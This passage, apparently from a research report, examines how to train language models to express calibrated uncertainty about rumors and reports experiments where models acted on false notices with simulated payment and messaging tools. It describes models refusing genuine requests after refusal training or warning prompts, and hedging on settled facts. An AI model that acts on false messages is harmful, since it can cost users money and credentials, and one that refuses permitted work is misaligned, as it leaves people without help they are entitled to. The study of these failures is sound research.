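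The training has two stages. In the first, the model writes many paragraphs on a subject, and a second model summarizes them, giving each claim a confidence based on how many paragraphs contain it. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band as the answer to a music question and 5% name another, the summary includes roughly those probabilities. The first model then trains on the summaries. In the second stage, a simulated reader uses the first model's text to predict the answer to a question, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigns to the right answer.

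The model trained to express uncertainty was much better calibrated than models trained only to be factual, and about as accurate. This also held for scientific and biomedical questions and for biographies, none of which were in the training data.

The first stage could make the model overconfident about a rumor. If 90% of the paragraphs repeat the rumor, the summary states 90% confidence, even if they all reflect the same false story in the training data. Only the second stage could correct this, and it requires the right answer.

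### Training without a right answer

All of these methods calculate a reward by comparing an answer with the known truth, which is impossible for a rumor that nobody has settled. Tan and colleagues assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers. They leave open whether a model without enough information should say so with full confidence or offer a guess with almost no confidence.

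One way around the problem is to ask about the evidence instead of the event. "Who shot Charlie Kirk?" had no established answer on the evening of September 11, 2025, but "Have the authorities named a suspect?" did. A grader with dated news reports could mark answers to the second question right or wrong. This would train a model to describe the state of the evidence, as an assistant should when asked about a rumor, but it would not teach the model how likely the rumor is to be true.

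A developer could also train a model on old rumors whose outcome is now known. The model would see only posts and articles from before a certain date, state a probability, and receive a reward based on what later turned out to be true. But in the collection of Twitter rumors by Zubiaga and colleagues, nearly a third of the conversations concern rumors that were never settled, so an ordinary calibration reward could not use them. A developer could include them by asking the model for the probabilities that the rumor will be confirmed, disproved or still open after a year.

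The choice of training rumors also affects what a model learns. About 70% of the settled conversations concern true rumors, so a model could achieve perfect calibration on them by always answering "70%". In the collection of professional fact-checks that Wack and Warren cite, only 8% of the verdicts were "true", so a model trained on those could learn to always answer "8%". Its Brier score on the Twitter rumors would be (0.70 − 0.08)² + 0.21 = 0.59, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering "50%". A calibration reward teaches a model the share of true claims in its training set, which may differ greatly from the share among the rumors users ask about.

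The model must also not already know the outcome. If its pretraining data includes later reports, it can get a high reward by remembering what happened, without learning to judge early evidence. The rumors would therefore have to be newer than the model's training data. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) used recent events for this reason in *Beyond Belief*, but they warn that doing so cannot guarantee that a model has never seen the information.

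Forecasting questions are another substitute. A model could estimate the chance that prosecutors will charge someone by Friday, and a program could score the estimate on Saturday. The outcome can't be in the training data because it hasn't happened yet. Tan and colleagues list event forecasting among the uses of stated confidence and cite a 2025 project in which Turtel and colleagues trained models on real outcomes. They also cite Bereket and Leskovec (2025), who found that GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, makes models overconfident when outcomes are partly random. Damani and colleagues used a modified version of GRPO.

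Forecasting also differs somewhat from judging a rumor. "Will officials confirm by Friday that the concert is happening?" has a clear answer on Saturday, but that answer would be "no" for a true rumor that officials never confirm. A model trained on such questions could become good at predicting official statements but remain poor at judging what has already happened. Damani, Band, Tan and their colleagues trained on neither forecasts nor old rumors, so their results only indirectly support training on either.

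### Would a model doubt a familiar rumor?

A calibration reward teaches a model to turn whatever signals it has into a probability. In trivia, familiarity is a useful signal because models rarely make errors about facts that appear many times in the training data, such as country capitals. A model could therefore earn a high reward by stating high confidence in familiar claims and low confidence in unfamiliar ones. The same habit could make it overconfident about viral rumors, which are familiar but may be false.

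In an invented example, a model answers 90% of training questions correctly on familiar subjects and 30% on unfamiliar ones. It learns to state those two figures as its confidence, which makes it perfectly calibrated on the training questions. Users then ask about 100 viral rumors, all familiar from pretraining, of which 70 are true. The model gives each one a 90% chance of being true. Its Brier score is (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.21 = 0.25, no better than answering "50%" every time. Training on more trivia questions would not correct the error, because familiarity predicts accuracy well on trivia.

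Damani and colleagues' results don't show whether this happens, since none of their test sets consists of popular misconceptions, disputed claims or news. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* provides encouraging but less direct evidence, citing work that shows later training reduces some errors models copy from their training data, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. As with TruthfulQA, though, success with old myths is weak evidence of how a model will handle new rumors.

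Comparing a model's answers wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) warns that agreement among a model's answers is not independent evidence, because they may all repeat one memorized error. A model that had learned a rumor thoroughly would give the same answer twice and pass the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used.

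Models do seem to have some signals other than familiarity. Kanaan and colleagues had three models rate the credibility of 490 claims that fact-checkers had found false and 466 items of credible news, all published since September 2024. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were:

| Model | False claims | Credible news |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.56 | 5.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.67 | 4.76 |
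| GPT-4o mini | 2.77 | 5.20 |

The gaps barely changed after the researchers removed quotations, attributions and the names of American politicians. Training might turn such judgments into accurate probabilities. However, the false claims and the news items differed in source and format, so the models may have been responding partly to style. A credibility rating is also not a probability, so these figures don't measure calibration.

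### Training against false messages

The main experiments in *Beyond Belief* tested whether models act on false messages. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini generated 196 false notices, such as demands for payment or announcements about schedules, and Kanaan and colleagues paired each with a genuine notice. Five models first rated a notice's credibility. A user then asked them to act on it with simulated tools for payments, messages, web forms and calendars.

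Low ratings did not reliably prevent harmful actions. When the models rated a false notice 3 or lower out of 7, they still took the harmful action 27% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every false request for a payment or a password, but it acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules, places and procedures, which it had rated 1.70 on average. Asking for a rating did make the models more careful, since the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points when the question was left out.

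The researchers then fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices, each paired with a refusal, and 249 genuine notices, each paired with the correct action. They trained control models only on genuine notices. The test used 204 real-world false messages from fact-checking archives and text-message scams, along with 203 genuine requests. Results for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

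| Model | Acted on false messages: untrained | Genuine notices only | With refusals | Carried out genuine requests: genuine notices only | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

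Training on refusals greatly reduced harmful actions when the models rated each message first. Llama then did about three points worse on genuine requests, and Gemma failed to carry out about one genuine request in six. Without the rating step, the training reduced harmful actions less but barely affected performance on genuine requests. Llama's improvement without that step also varied so much between the three runs that it may not be reliable. Training only on genuine notices made both models act on more false messages, which suggests that examples of helpful behavior can make a model less careful.

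The experiment shows that training on synthetic falsehoods can carry over to real ones, but it didn't test whether models state rumors as fact. A model could refuse to make a payment and still tell the user that the claim behind it is true. Most rumors also don't involve a request to act, and only 2.1% of the false claims in the researchers' wider archive included a direct one. Because the training taught models to refuse, not to estimate probabilities, the results can't show whether they became better calibrated.

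### The cost of hedging on settled facts

Training a model to be cautious can also make it hedge on settled facts. Suppose a model is rightly 99% sure that Kirk died of a gunshot wound. With a threshold of 0.9, stating the cause has an expected score of 0.99 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.90, while answering "I don't know" scores 0. The calibration reward penalizes hedging less. Giving the answer with 99% confidence scores 0.98 on average, and giving it with 70% confidence scores 0.90.

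The loss of accuracy varies by method. The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points. With the two-answer check of Kalai and colleagues, the share of correct answers fell by 3 to 13 points because the models declined to answer questions they had previously answered correctly.

A developer might accept some underconfidence to avoid false accusations. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. The strongest version lowered accuracy only slightly on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy on the easiest questions was 33%, compared with 53% for a model rewarded only for correct answers.

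Warnings in the prompt can do even more harm. Kanaan and colleagues told the models in advance that they might see misleading messages. Gemini 3.6 Flash then acted on 7% of the false notices, down from 29%, but it also carried out only 48% of the genuine requests, down from 89%. A test with only false notices would have missed this second, larger drop.
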